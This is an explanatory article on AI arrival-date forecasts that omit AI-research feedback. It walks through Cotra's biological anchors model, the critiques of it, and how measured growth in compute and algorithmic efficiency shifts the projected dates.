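# AI arrival dates from timeline models without AI research feedback

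## What a timeline model without research feedback is

An AI timeline model is a calculation that estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or influence on the world. Most models use a quantity that grows from year to year, its growth rate, and a threshold at which the quantity is enough for the milestone. The forecaster divides the gap between the quantity's current level and the threshold by the growth rate to get the time remaining. This gives a date, or a spread of dates if the forecaster enters ranges.

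Many recent models also include research feedback, the loop in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Researchers and programmers at AI companies already use AI systems in their work, and if those systems take over more of it, progress may speed up as they improve. Including this feedback brings the arrival date forward, but forecasters disagree about how far. Measuring its effect on a forecast requires the baseline date, which is the date the model gives without research feedback or with the feedback frozen at its present level.

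### From a growth rate to a date

The growing quantity is often training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI system. One such operation is a FLOP. The numbers are enormous and grow by multiplication, so forecasters measure distance in orders of magnitude, that is, in factors of ten. Let t₀ be the present year, E₀ the present level of the quantity, E* the threshold, and g the growth in orders of magnitude a year. The milestone then arrives at

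T = t₀ + log₁₀(E*/E₀) / g

Suppose a milestone needs a million times the present level, or six orders of magnitude more. At one order of magnitude a year, that takes six years. If the true threshold is ten times higher than the forecaster assumed, the milestone arrives one year later than forecast, but if growth is half as fast as expected, it arrives six years later. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the threshold and still get close to the right date, as long as growth is fast and the forecaster has estimated its rate well.

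E can also be something other than compute, such as the revenue of AI companies or the time horizon of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. With time horizons it is easier to count doublings, so the wait is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time.

Physical compute alone is an incomplete measure of progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. The yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is called algorithmic progress. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) combines the two into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software relative to a reference year. For example, one FLOP with 2025 software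 might do the work of ten FLOP with 2020 software. The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar, and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If spending contributes 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, cheaper hardware 0.1, and better algorithms 0.5, then g is 1, as in the example above.

Some forecasters project growth in physical compute alone and let algorithmic progress lower the threshold instead. The ratio of E* to E₀ shrinks at the same pace either way, so the date is the same. Both versions assume that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to build the AI in question with the ideas of the reference year. This is a substantial assumption, and Davidson states it openly.

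### Where research feedback enters

Research feedback means that AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander gives the example that some people at OpenAI probably use Codex, a programming assistant, to finish their software a little sooner. He supposes that this is 1% of the work of creating a new AI, and that a more advanced system might do 5% or 50%.

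In the formula, feedback turns g from a fixed number into one that rises with E. The forecaster can no longer do a single division and has to add up the time that each part of the growth in E takes at its own rate. In the six-year example, suppose that AI systems double the pace of algorithmic progress once they are halfway to the threshold. The first three orders of magnitude still take three years. After that, algorithms contribute 1.0 a year instead of 0.5 and compute still contributes 0.5, so the remaining three orders of magnitude take two years and the milestone arrives after five years. No speed-up at the halfway point, however large, could save more than three years, because the first three years would already have passed.

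The two equations of METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) show the loop in a small working model. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.) Write S for software efficiency, C for compute, L for human research labour, and f for the share of research tasks that AI can automate. Rearranged as a growth rate, the first equation is

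growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ / S^β

and the second makes f an S-shaped function of C · S, the effective compute of the best AI system. Humans work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so when f is one half, each remaining task gets twice the human labour. This does not double the output of research, because the exponent α is well below 1. The ranges that Thomas Kwa, the model's author, chose for his inputs imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35, and at 0.25 a doubling of labour yields only 19% more research. The division by S^β expresses that improvements get harder to find. Better software raises effective compute, which raises f, which raises the growth rate of software. Hold f constant and the loop is cut. Growth then depends on hiring, on the supply of compute and on the rising difficulty of the work, so a baseline without feedback need not have a constant growth rate.

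Progress can also accelerate without research feedback. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research behind the AI 2027 scenario, lets time horizons grow faster than exponentially for two reasons. The first is that AI systems do AI research. The second is that going from one-month to two-month tasks may take less new ability than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks, in which case each doubling comes sooner even if AI does none of the research. A run without research feedback can keep the second effect. Revenue also creates a feedback loop, because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. A spending trend may already include some of this loop, and removing research feedback does not remove it.

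### Three senses of "without feedback"

Some models have no term for feedback. The best-known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which estimates the necessary compute by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra projected algorithmic progress, computing prices and willingness to spend mainly from existing trends. Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes algorithmic progress in Cotra's report as a steady exponential. In such a model, what AI systems can do in 2035, for example, does not affect how fast algorithms improve in 2036. The model gives a baseline date directly, but it cannot show how feedback would change that date unless someone adds a feedback term.

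Other models include the feedback term but let the modeller switch it off. Lifland did this in a May 2025 appendix, which compares his models' forecasts with runs that omit the multiplier for AI-assisted research. This is the cleanest kind of baseline because nothing else in the model changes. The modeller still has to choose whether "off" means that AI gives no help at all or that it keeps giving as much as it does today. Suppose that in the six-year example AI tools already make algorithmic progress 10% faster than unaided humans would. The wait is six years if the help stays at that level, but removing it lowers growth to about 0.95 orders of magnitude a year and lengthens the wait to 6.3 years. The gap is small while AI help is small, and it widens as the model's starting year moves forward and the help grows.

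A forecaster can also extend a past trend. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) did this with time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They say that automating AI research would probably speed up the trend, but they leave it out of the extrapolation. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group that Lifland belongs to, gives this omission as one reason to build a fuller model. But the researchers whose work produced the trend had AI tools, at least in its later years, so the slope already includes any speedup from those tools. Extending the trend therefore assumes that future researchers will get roughly the average AI help of the years it covers. That average should be below the latest year's level for a trend that starts in 2019, but may be close to it for one that starts in 2024.

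### Years saved

The number of years feedback saves is the baseline date minus the date with feedback. In the example with six orders of magnitude, this is six years minus five, or one year. The difference is due to feedback alone only if both runs use the same milestone, threshold and inputs, such as the starting level, the growth of spending and the number of human researchers. Otherwise it also includes the effects of other changes, and nobody can tell from the two dates how much each change contributed.

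The framework in Davidson's report gives a median date of 2043 for AGI, ten years before the 2053 that he cites for biological anchors, and it uses the same estimates of how much training compute AGI needs. The ten-year difference doesn't measure the effect of feedback alone, because Davidson also allowed for larger spending on the biggest training run and for the possibility that vast amounts of compute for running AI systems would bring full automation sooner.

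The same report contains a sounder comparison. Davidson asks how long it takes to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His full model gives about 12 years with human investment alone and about 5 with automation switched on, so automation saves 7 years. He also made a rougher calculation without automation, in which progress of four orders of magnitude at half an order a year takes 8 years. Using that as the baseline would reduce the saving to 3 years, even though the run with automation is the same. The 7-year saving includes more than research feedback, because automation in his model also grows the economy, which increases the money available for training runs. It also measures the change in the interval between two levels of automation, and the arrival date need not move by the same amount.

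The number of years saved also depends on the baseline. If every growth rate in the six-year example were halved, the baseline wait would be twelve years, and the same doubling of algorithmic progress at the halfway point would shorten it to ten, saving two years instead of one. So a figure for years saved in a slow forecast does not apply to a fast one, even if both forecasters agree exactly on how useful AI is to researchers.

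Most published comparisons subtract one median from another. Each median is estimated from simulated futures, and Lifland cautions that his medians, from 5,000 simulations each, are not precise to within a month or two. A difference of that size between two runs may be noise.

### The milestones

Forecasters predict dates for different milestones, and a date for one milestone cannot serve as the baseline for another. Five milestones come up repeatedly, listed below from least to most demanding, as forecasters usually rank them.

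| Milestone | What it requires | Definition from |
|---|---|---|
| One-month horizon | AI completes, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled human 167 working hours | Kwa and colleagues |
| Automated coder | AI replaces the whole coding staff of an AI company, on 5% of the company's compute | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman coder | On 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer | Lifland and Jurkovic |
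| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | AI performs about all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional | Davidson |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did | Cotra, in the summary by Epoch AI |

The one-month horizon comes before the superhuman coder because the tasks behind it are simpler. In one of their two models, Lifland and Jurkovic treat month-long projects with clear instructions and ready-made tests as an early step. The AI must then learn to handle much larger bodies of code, work without outside feedback, and run several connected projects at once, and it must become fast and cheap. The early step also requires 80% reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability are four to six times shorter than at 50%, so a system that meets this requirement would have a 50% horizon of several months. The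 order is still uncertain, because Jurkovic's range for the horizon that a superhuman coder needs starts at 16 hours, and at that value the superhuman coder would come first.

The two coding milestones differ mainly in efficiency. An automated coder has to match the human coding staff, while a superhuman coder has to outnumber and outpace it thirtyfold. Neither has to be able to judge which experiments are worth running. AI Futures Project treats that judgement as a separate skill and expects AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks to arrive later still. The group uses "AGI" only as a loose name for the whole cluster of advanced milestones, so its dates can't be compared directly with Davidson's.

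Transformative AI is the hardest milestone to place, because it is defined by its effects, while the other four are defined by abilities. It could come early. Kwa and colleagues do not rule out that a system with a one-month horizon would already transform society. It could also come well after AGI if companies and governments are slow to use the systems. Davidson guesses in his post that going from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks in actual deployment would take about ten years. Cotra avoids most of this difficulty by asking about ability, specifically when a developer could afford to train a model that would have such an impact if many copies of it were running. Her milestone is therefore close enough to AGI for Davidson to use her estimates of the necessary compute for his own.

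## Biological anchors: how the 2020 model reached a date near 2050

Ajeya Cotra wrote her report in 2020 while she was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. The report is a draft of more than 200 pages, according to Epoch AI. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that nothing had shaped his view of timelines more than the report, leaving aside his trust in other people's judgement.

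The calculation in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) has two steps. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, then projected when a developer could afford that much. The resulting date does not include the time the training itself would take.

### The training formula

Cotra defined a "transformative" model as one that would raise the economy's growth rate about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to roughly 30%. She pictured either AI workers that could take over a wide range of jobs or an automated scientist that could speed up research and development much more than tenfold.

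Nobody can calculate from first principles how much compute such a system needs. Cotra therefore looked for quantities in biology that might be of a similar size, and called them anchors. There are six, and three of them start from the human brain and share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K · P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she assumed the model would need ten times that because human designs are probably still less efficient than evolved ones. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Based on the proportions of existing neural networks, she estimated P at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly less than the number of synapses in the brain. The term K · P^α is the number of training examples a model of this size needs. Cotra estimated from existing systems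 that α is about 0.8 and K is about 1,700.

The remaining factor, H, is the effective horizon length, Cotra's term for how many seconds of experience a model needs before it gets a useful signal of how well it is doing. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets such a signal almost at once, whereas a model that learns to run a company might not get one for years. H describes training, unlike the time horizon in the previous section, which describes finished systems.

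With H at 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours, multiplying the central values gives 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values, and her median for this case is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about seven times lower.

H was her largest source of uncertainty. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and raising H from half a minute to a year multiplies the compute by a million. She therefore split the range into three anchors. The short horizon runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long from 12 days to 32 years.

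The argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly AI systems learn. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, but it was still much less useful than a human in almost every job that involves language. A transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand and thought it more likely that training would have to discover it, a process known as meta-learning. Evolution gave animals this ability by selecting over many generations, each lasting months or years, so an AI system might also need months or years of experience per example.

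She also saw several ways around this. Human overseers can reward immediate steps that tend to lead to good results later, much as adults praise a child for doing homework. Researchers can break a long chain of reasoning into short steps and train a model on those. Some skills learned on tasks lasting minutes may also carry over to tasks lasting days. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty. Cotra expected such methods to be more practical in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and said a more accurate model would raise the probability of short horizons over time. Her model keeps these probabilities fixed, so its forecast is somewhat later than her reasoning would suggest.

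### The other three anchors and the weights

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. This is only ten times what DeepMind had used in 2019 for AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Cotra multiplied the figure by a thousand, partly because AI systems need much more practice than people. AlphaStar, for example, had practiced for the equivalent of about 10,000 human lifetimes.

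Cotra suspected that even 10²⁷ FLOP was too low. AlphaStar's training had cost around $1 million, and if a somewhat larger run could transform the economy, some company would probably have paid for it already. She therefore ruled out every requirement below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and assigned less probability to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This raised the lifetime anchor's median to about 10²⁸ FLOP and barely changed the anchors with higher compute estimates.

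For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain's speed and the long horizon but replaced the parameter count with the size of the human genome, 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes. The idea is that evolution searched for a compact set of instructions for building a brain, rather than through all possible brains. Far fewer parameters mean far fewer training examples, and the median falls to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra reasoned that if this anchor were right, a little over $2 million of compute should have been enough in 2020 to train a system that learns a new video game as quickly as a person does. She estimated that an ordinary neural network would need about $200 million of compute. Researchers had tried to build systems that learn this way and had made little progress, which she counted as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

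The evolution anchor requires the most computation. It adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that this history lasted 10¹⁶ seconds and that, on average, 10²¹ animals were alive at a time, each about as simple as a nematode worm and performing 10⁴ FLOP a second. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. She thought human engineers could very likely do better than evolution. On this scale, AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than one second of evolution, so AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

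| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain up to age 32, times 1,000, then corrected upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, signal after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, signal after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, signal after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
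| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, signal after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, so the weights matter a great deal, and Cotra admits that they rest on intuition. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected the tricks for shortening the horizon to partly work. Overall, she gave an 80% chance that the compute in the long-horizon estimate, or less, would be enough, though she could see how someone else would say one third. For the last row, "none of these", 25% seemed defensible to her, but she did not see how anyone would defend 50% or more. In calculating the date, she treated this row as meaning no transformative AI this century.

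### From compute to a date

The second step involves three growing quantities, the first of which is the compute a dollar buys. Cotra put this at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until a dollar bought 10²⁴ FLOP, then stop falling.

The second is willingness to spend. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that cost then doubles every 2 or 2.5 years (published versions of her inputs differ). A run's cost cannot exceed 1% of the yearly output of the leading economy, which grows by 3% a year. For an economy the size of the American one, about $21 trillion in 2020, the limit would be a little under $500 billion per run in the late 2040s.

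The third is algorithmic progress, which lowers the compute requirement. Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, with halving times between 2 and 3.5 years, because researchers can aim directly at an image recognition benchmark but have no such benchmark for a transformative model. She also limited the total gain for each anchor, and assumed faster progress and a higher limit for anchors that require more compute because they have more room to improve.

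The medium-horizon anchor shows how these numbers produce a date. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The median requirement is 3 × 10³⁴, which leaves a gap of 7.9 orders of magnitude. Cheaper computing closes 0.12 of these a year and higher spending another 0.12, if spending doubles every 2.5 years. Better algorithms add 0.15. The previous section's formula then gives

T = 2025 + 7.9 / 0.39 ≈ 2045

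If spending doubles every two years, the gap closes faster at first, but spending reaches its ceiling around 2042 and the date moves only to 2044.

The last column below shows the year the same calculation gives for each of the six anchors. These simplified figures use each anchor's median and treat every limit as a sudden stop. They are not part of Cotra's own output.

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Largest total gain from algorithms | Median becomes affordable |
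|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2029 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 2038 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2045 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2045 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2063 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 2078 |

The medium and long anchors are 3.5 orders of magnitude apart, a distance that would take nine years to cover at the earlier pace but takes eighteen in the model. By the late 2040s, spending has reached its ceiling and can grow only as fast as the economy, and algorithmic progress for the medium anchor has also reached its limit. Progress then slows to about 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, a third of the earlier pace.

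### The distribution of dates

Cotra gave each anchor a wide spread of possible requirements around its median and combined the spreads by weight. This produced a probability that enough compute would be affordable by each year. Epoch AI lists the probability as 8% by 2030, 10% by 2031, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

The figure of 2050, which commentators quote just as often, is Cotra's own overall median. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison of Cotra's inputs with those from a forecasting tournament, distinguishes this median from the model's result, which was a probability of about 46% by 2050. Cotra also considered evidence outside the model, but it changed the answer little. The model's baseline date is therefore 2052, one year before the 2053 that Davidson cites.

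The median for the whole mixture is later than the medium anchor's 2045 for two reasons. First, in 10% of cases transformative AI does not arrive this century. Second, because of the slowdown after the mid-2040s, a higher requirement delays the date more than an equally lower one brings it forward. If the medium anchor's true requirement is ten times lower than its median, the date moves only two or three years earlier, to about 2043. If it is ten times higher, the date moves six years later, to 2051, and a further factor of ten adds another seven or eight years.

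### No allowance for AI-assisted research

The model has no term for feedback from AI research. Cotra entered one fixed halving time per anchor, and computing prices and spending follow set curves, so 2052 can serve as a no-feedback baseline without adjustment.

Cotra's report describes ways AI could help researchers, but her model has no term for the resulting speed-up. She judged the code-completion tools of 2019 and 2020 "already a little bit useful for speeding up routine coding". She also thought it likely that models with short horizons could automate more than 5% of economically valuable work, or make it much more efficient, and her list of suitable jobs includes helping researchers with routine code and finding errors in it. But she included AI that speeds up research by a large factor only as one of the two forms that a transformative model might take. Davidson later built his model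 by adding the speed-up that comes before transformative AI.

The baseline is also unusually free of feedback. Cotra's halving times can hardly contain any, because her main evidence on algorithms covers 2012 to 2019, when AI tools did almost none of the work of AI research.

### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She put the probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had put it at 15% by 2036.

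She had three main reasons: she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, she had come to think that training on short horizons might be enough, and the field had progressed surprisingly fast. She also listed factors that could slow things down, including possible regulation, the enormous investments required, and the difficulty of turning capable AI into economic impact.

The first reason, a lower bar, means that some of the ten-year shift comes from forecasting a different milestone. The second reason, moving weight from the medium-horizon anchor to the short-horizon anchor, brings the whole distribution forward. The median of the short-horizon anchor becomes affordable in about 2038, compared with about 2045 for the medium-horizon anchor.

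The new figures are rough. They imply almost 4 percentage points of probability per year from 2036 to 2040, then only 1 point per year until 2050. Someone who still held them in 2040, with no transformative AI yet, would have to give it just a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. This drop in the yearly rate is surprisingly steep for a technology that would by then seem close.

The 2040 date is also less useful than the 2052 one for comparing timelines with and without feedback. It is Cotra's overall judgement rather than the output of a fixed set of inputs, so it may reflect her expectations about AI-assisted research.

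### Yudkowsky's objection: a new paradigm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thought that the anchors had no bearing on the question. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains his argument that evolution produced intelligence through natural selection, while researchers try to produce it by working things out in laboratories. He considers these methods so different that the compute evolution used is no guide to how much researchers will need. The neural-network anchors have a milder form of the same problem, because they assume that a transformative model will look like a very large version of the networks of 2020. If researchers find a fundamentally different way to build AI, the compute requirement could be anything.

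He also pointed to the poor record of earlier forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Yudkowsky suspected that forecasters mostly choose dates about thirty years away, a pattern known as Platt's law, and a 2020 report with a date of 2050 fits it. The evidence for the law is thin, though. Moravec's two forecasts were 22 and 41 years ahead, and Cotra's revised date was only 18 years away when she published it.

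In Yudkowsky's critique, which he wrote as a dialogue, his version of Open Philanthropy replies that the model already includes algorithmic progress, with the computing requirement halving every two to three years, and that critics can speed this up as much as they like without changing the result very much. The arithmetic above supports this, largely because Cotra capped the total gain from algorithms. If the requirement for the medium anchor halves every year instead of every two, algorithmic progress reaches its thousandfold limit in 2035, but the date stays at 2045 because cheaper computing and higher spending still have to close the remaining gap. Without the limit, the date would be about 2040. This weakens the defence, since a new paradigm could break the cap. For the same reason, adding research feedback to the model would change little if the caps stayed in place.

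Cotra distinguished steady improvements from a breakthrough that makes an impossible training problem feasible. Her spreadsheet allows the 10% probability assigned to "none of these" to shrink over the century, so a breakthrough can make training feasible in cases where all the anchors fail. The model does not allow for a breakthrough that cuts the anchors' own compute requirements by a factor of a million.

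Karnofsky answered differently. He thinks most of Yudkowsky's criticism attacks assumptions that the report expressly does not make about how transformative AI will come about. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he agrees with most of the specific complaints about the method but still finds it useful because it sets limits on plausible dates. On this reading, Cotra estimated when one expensive way of building transformative AI will become possible. A new paradigm would be cheaper and would bring the date forward.

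That is a good answer to someone who dismisses the report altogether, but it means giving up 2052 as the median. If AI becomes affordable by 2052 even without new ideas, the most likely date is earlier, and the model doesn't show how much earlier. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander finds that most of those who challenged Cotra's assumptions were wrong, above all about whether larger training runs would keep producing better AI. He also finds a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Later measurements put algorithmic progress well above the rates she had assumed, so the date could be too late even without a change of paradigm.

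### Nostalgebraist's objection: the price of compute

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist criticized a different part of the model, arguing that the result depends on computing prices continuing to fall for decades, whatever one thinks of brains and genomes.

For the medium anchor, cheaper computing supplies 2.4 of the 7.9 orders of magnitude that separate 2025 from the requirement. Better algorithms supply more, as does higher spending in the version with the faster doubling time. But algorithms and spending both have limits. If prices stopped falling in 2025, both would reach their limits before the gap closed, and the median requirement would remain unaffordable for the rest of the century. If prices fell half as fast, halving every five years, the date would move from 2045 to 2059. The anchors that require less computation depend much less on prices. With prices frozen in 2025, the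 short-horizon median would still become affordable in about 2045, seven years later than if prices kept falling as assumed.

Cotra largely concedes the point. She considers her price forecasts unreliable after about 2040, and she set a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar because prices cannot keep falling forever. But this limit hardly affects the median, because at her forecast rate prices would not reach it until 2078.

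Karnofsky's defence is weaker here than against Yudkowsky. A new paradigm could only make AI arrive before the model's date, so the date could still be a rough upper limit. If prices stalled, AI would arrive after that date unless higher spending or better algorithms made up the difference. Using 2052 as an upper limit therefore requires believing that prices will keep falling or that a short horizon will be enough.

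## Biological anchors with measured growth rates

Cotra set her growth rates in 2020, and Epoch AI has since measured how fast training compute grew and algorithms improved. Putting the measured rates into her model while keeping her compute requirement shows how far the date moves. John Crox's 2025 post, *Takeoff speeds update*, compares Epoch AI's measurements with the assumptions of Davidson's model, and Alexander's 2026 review in Astral Codex Ten extends the comparison to Cotra. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7.

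### Assumed and measured growth

The table shows yearly multiples, so 1.3 means growth of 30% a year. Entries with an asterisk are arithmetic from published inputs.

| | Cotra's inputs from 2025 on | Cotra and Davidson, per Alexander | Davidson's model, per Crox | Measured, per Alexander | Measured, per Crox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.3–1.4* | – | 1.9* | – | 2.5 |
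| Compute per dollar | 1.3* | – | very slow growth | – | 1.35–1.6 |
| Physical compute | 1.7–1.9* | 2.8* | 1.9* | 3.6 | 4–5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2–1.4* | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.1–2.6* | 3.6 | 2.5 | 10.7 | 12 |

The figure 3.6 appears once as the assumed growth of effective compute and once as the measured growth of physical compute alone.

Both comparisons put algorithmic progress at 1.3 times a year assumed and 3 measured, but they differ on physical compute. Alexander thinks Cotra was close on spending and on the price of compute. That seems to conflict with the first column, but it fits her spending forecast for the years before 2025. Cotra guessed that the most expensive unpublished run of 2020 had cost $2 million to $8 million, and she forecast a record of $1 billion for 2025. That implies growth of 2.6 to 3.5 times a year, and the measured rate is about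 2.5. She forecast the spending boom rather well, but expected growth to slow to 1.3 or 1.4 times a year after 2025.

### Twelve orders of magnitude

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Alexander puts the distance from there to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, which ends at 10³⁵ FLOP, a little above the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. The dates below are arithmetic, with growth held constant:

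- at 3.6 times a year, 12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years, or about 2042
- at 10.7 times a year, 12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 11.7 years, or about 2032

The date moves ten years earlier with the same threshold and no term for research feedback. Alexander also thinks AI systems have barely begun to speed up their own development. If he is right, any feedback already included in the measured growth rates explains little of the shift.

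Most of the change in the arrival date comes from algorithms. Raising algorithmic progress alone from 1.3 to 3 gives 2033, whereas correcting only physical compute gives 2038. An error in a level moves the date much less than the error in algorithmic growth does. In 2022, Cotra raised her estimate of the compute a dollar would buy in 2025 about tenfold, from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, because newer chips were better, large companies paid less than the rental price she had used, and developers kept their chips busier. At the growth rate she assumed after 2025, that correction moves the date by two or three years, compared with more than eight for the error in algorithmic growth.

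With Crox's totals the gap is wider. If growth is 2.5 times a year, AI arrives after 30 years, in 2050, while at 12 times a year it arrives in 2031. Physical compute and algorithms then account for about equal shares of the difference. The claim that a single parameter spoiled the forecast therefore holds for Alexander's version of the assumptions but is too strong for Crox's.

### Why Cotra's median was later than 2042

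Even the assumed growth, if held constant at 3.6 times a year, reaches the threshold in 2042, ten years before the model's median of 2052. Part of the gap arises because the model slows the growth of effective compute for the medium-horizon anchor to about 2.5 times a year after 2025, so that the anchor's median becomes affordable in 2045. The remaining seven years come from including the other anchors and a 10% chance that none of them is right.

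Cotra's limits on spending and algorithms delay the corrected date. The 2032 figure requires algorithms to become about 370,000 times more efficient than in 2020, but she allowed the medium-horizon anchor a total gain of only 1,000 times. At 3 times a year, algorithms reach that limit in 2026. Spending that grows 2.5 times a year from $1 billion reaches her ceiling of 1% of the American economy in 2031. After that, only cheaper chips and economic growth close the remaining gap, and the median becomes affordable in about 2040. Changing only the growth rates therefore brings this anchor forward by five years, from 2045 to 2040. A date in the early 2030s also requires dropping the limit on algorithms.

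It isn't clear whether to lift Cotra's limits, which she set by judgement. Five years of measured growth at 3 times a year gives a gain of about 240 times, which is not yet enough to test a limit of 1,000. A limit that the measured trend reaches within six years looks too low, but nobody has shown that the trend can continue to a gain of 370,000 times.

Physical compute is a tighter constraint. On the path to 2032, the last training run uses about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Crox expects energy to become a serious obstacle at around 10²⁹, and thinks spending can keep its present pace only until about 2030, when each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A training run that grows 3.6 times a year takes a rising share of that supply,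 which can't continue indefinitely. Still, a gradual slowdown adds only about a year to the time needed for the twelve orders of magnitude in Crox's central scenario, where growth in physical compute falls to 2.5 times a year by about 2030 and algorithmic progress slows more gently.

### How the estimate for algorithms came out so low

Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source, Hernandez and Brown's study, compared only six image classifiers, all trained to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. They found a 44-fold saving, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra also had a colleague's reading of a 2013 survey of six fields, which suggested between 1.3-fold and 1.9-fold a year.

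She then lowered the figure to between 1.2 and 1.4, partly because researchers had no benchmark to aim at. She also thought a transformative model might need separate advances in, say, vision, language and the control of movement, so halving the total requirement would take longer than halving it for one task. She saw "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and expected many readers to change it, some in the other direction.

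Alexander's version of the assumptions gives 2038 instead of 2042 when 1.7 replaces 1.3. The downward adjustment therefore moved the date about four years later, and the gap between image classifiers and frontier AI moved it another five.

Alexander attributes that gap to task difficulty, which he says changes the apparent speed of algorithmic progress about tenfold. Researchers have already found most of the savings on easy tasks, while more remain to be found on hard ones, and matching AlexNet was easy compared with advancing the frontier. If he is right, Cotra adjusted in the wrong direction, because she expected a narrow benchmark to exaggerate progress and it understated it.

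Her choice of source was reasonable, though. *The longest training run*, an analysis of how long it is worth training a single model, described Hernandez and Brown's measurement as partly outdated but still the best work in the area.

### Current estimates of algorithmic progress

The measured rate of 3 is uncertain. Current estimates of the yearly growth factor include about 3, about 6, and a range from 16 to 60. The last column below is again arithmetic, assuming that physical compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and that the distance from 2020 is twelve orders of magnitude.

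| Algorithmic progress per year | Where the figure comes from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Cotra's and Davidson's assumption | 2038 |
| 1.7 | Hernandez and Brown's image classifiers | 2035 |
| 2.5 | Epoch AI's estimate of December 2022 | 2033 |
| 3 | Epoch AI's later estimate, used by Crox and Alexander | 2032 |
| 6 | A higher current estimate | 2029 |
| 16 | Catch-up progress, low end | 2027 |
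| 60 | Catch-up progress, high end | 2025 |

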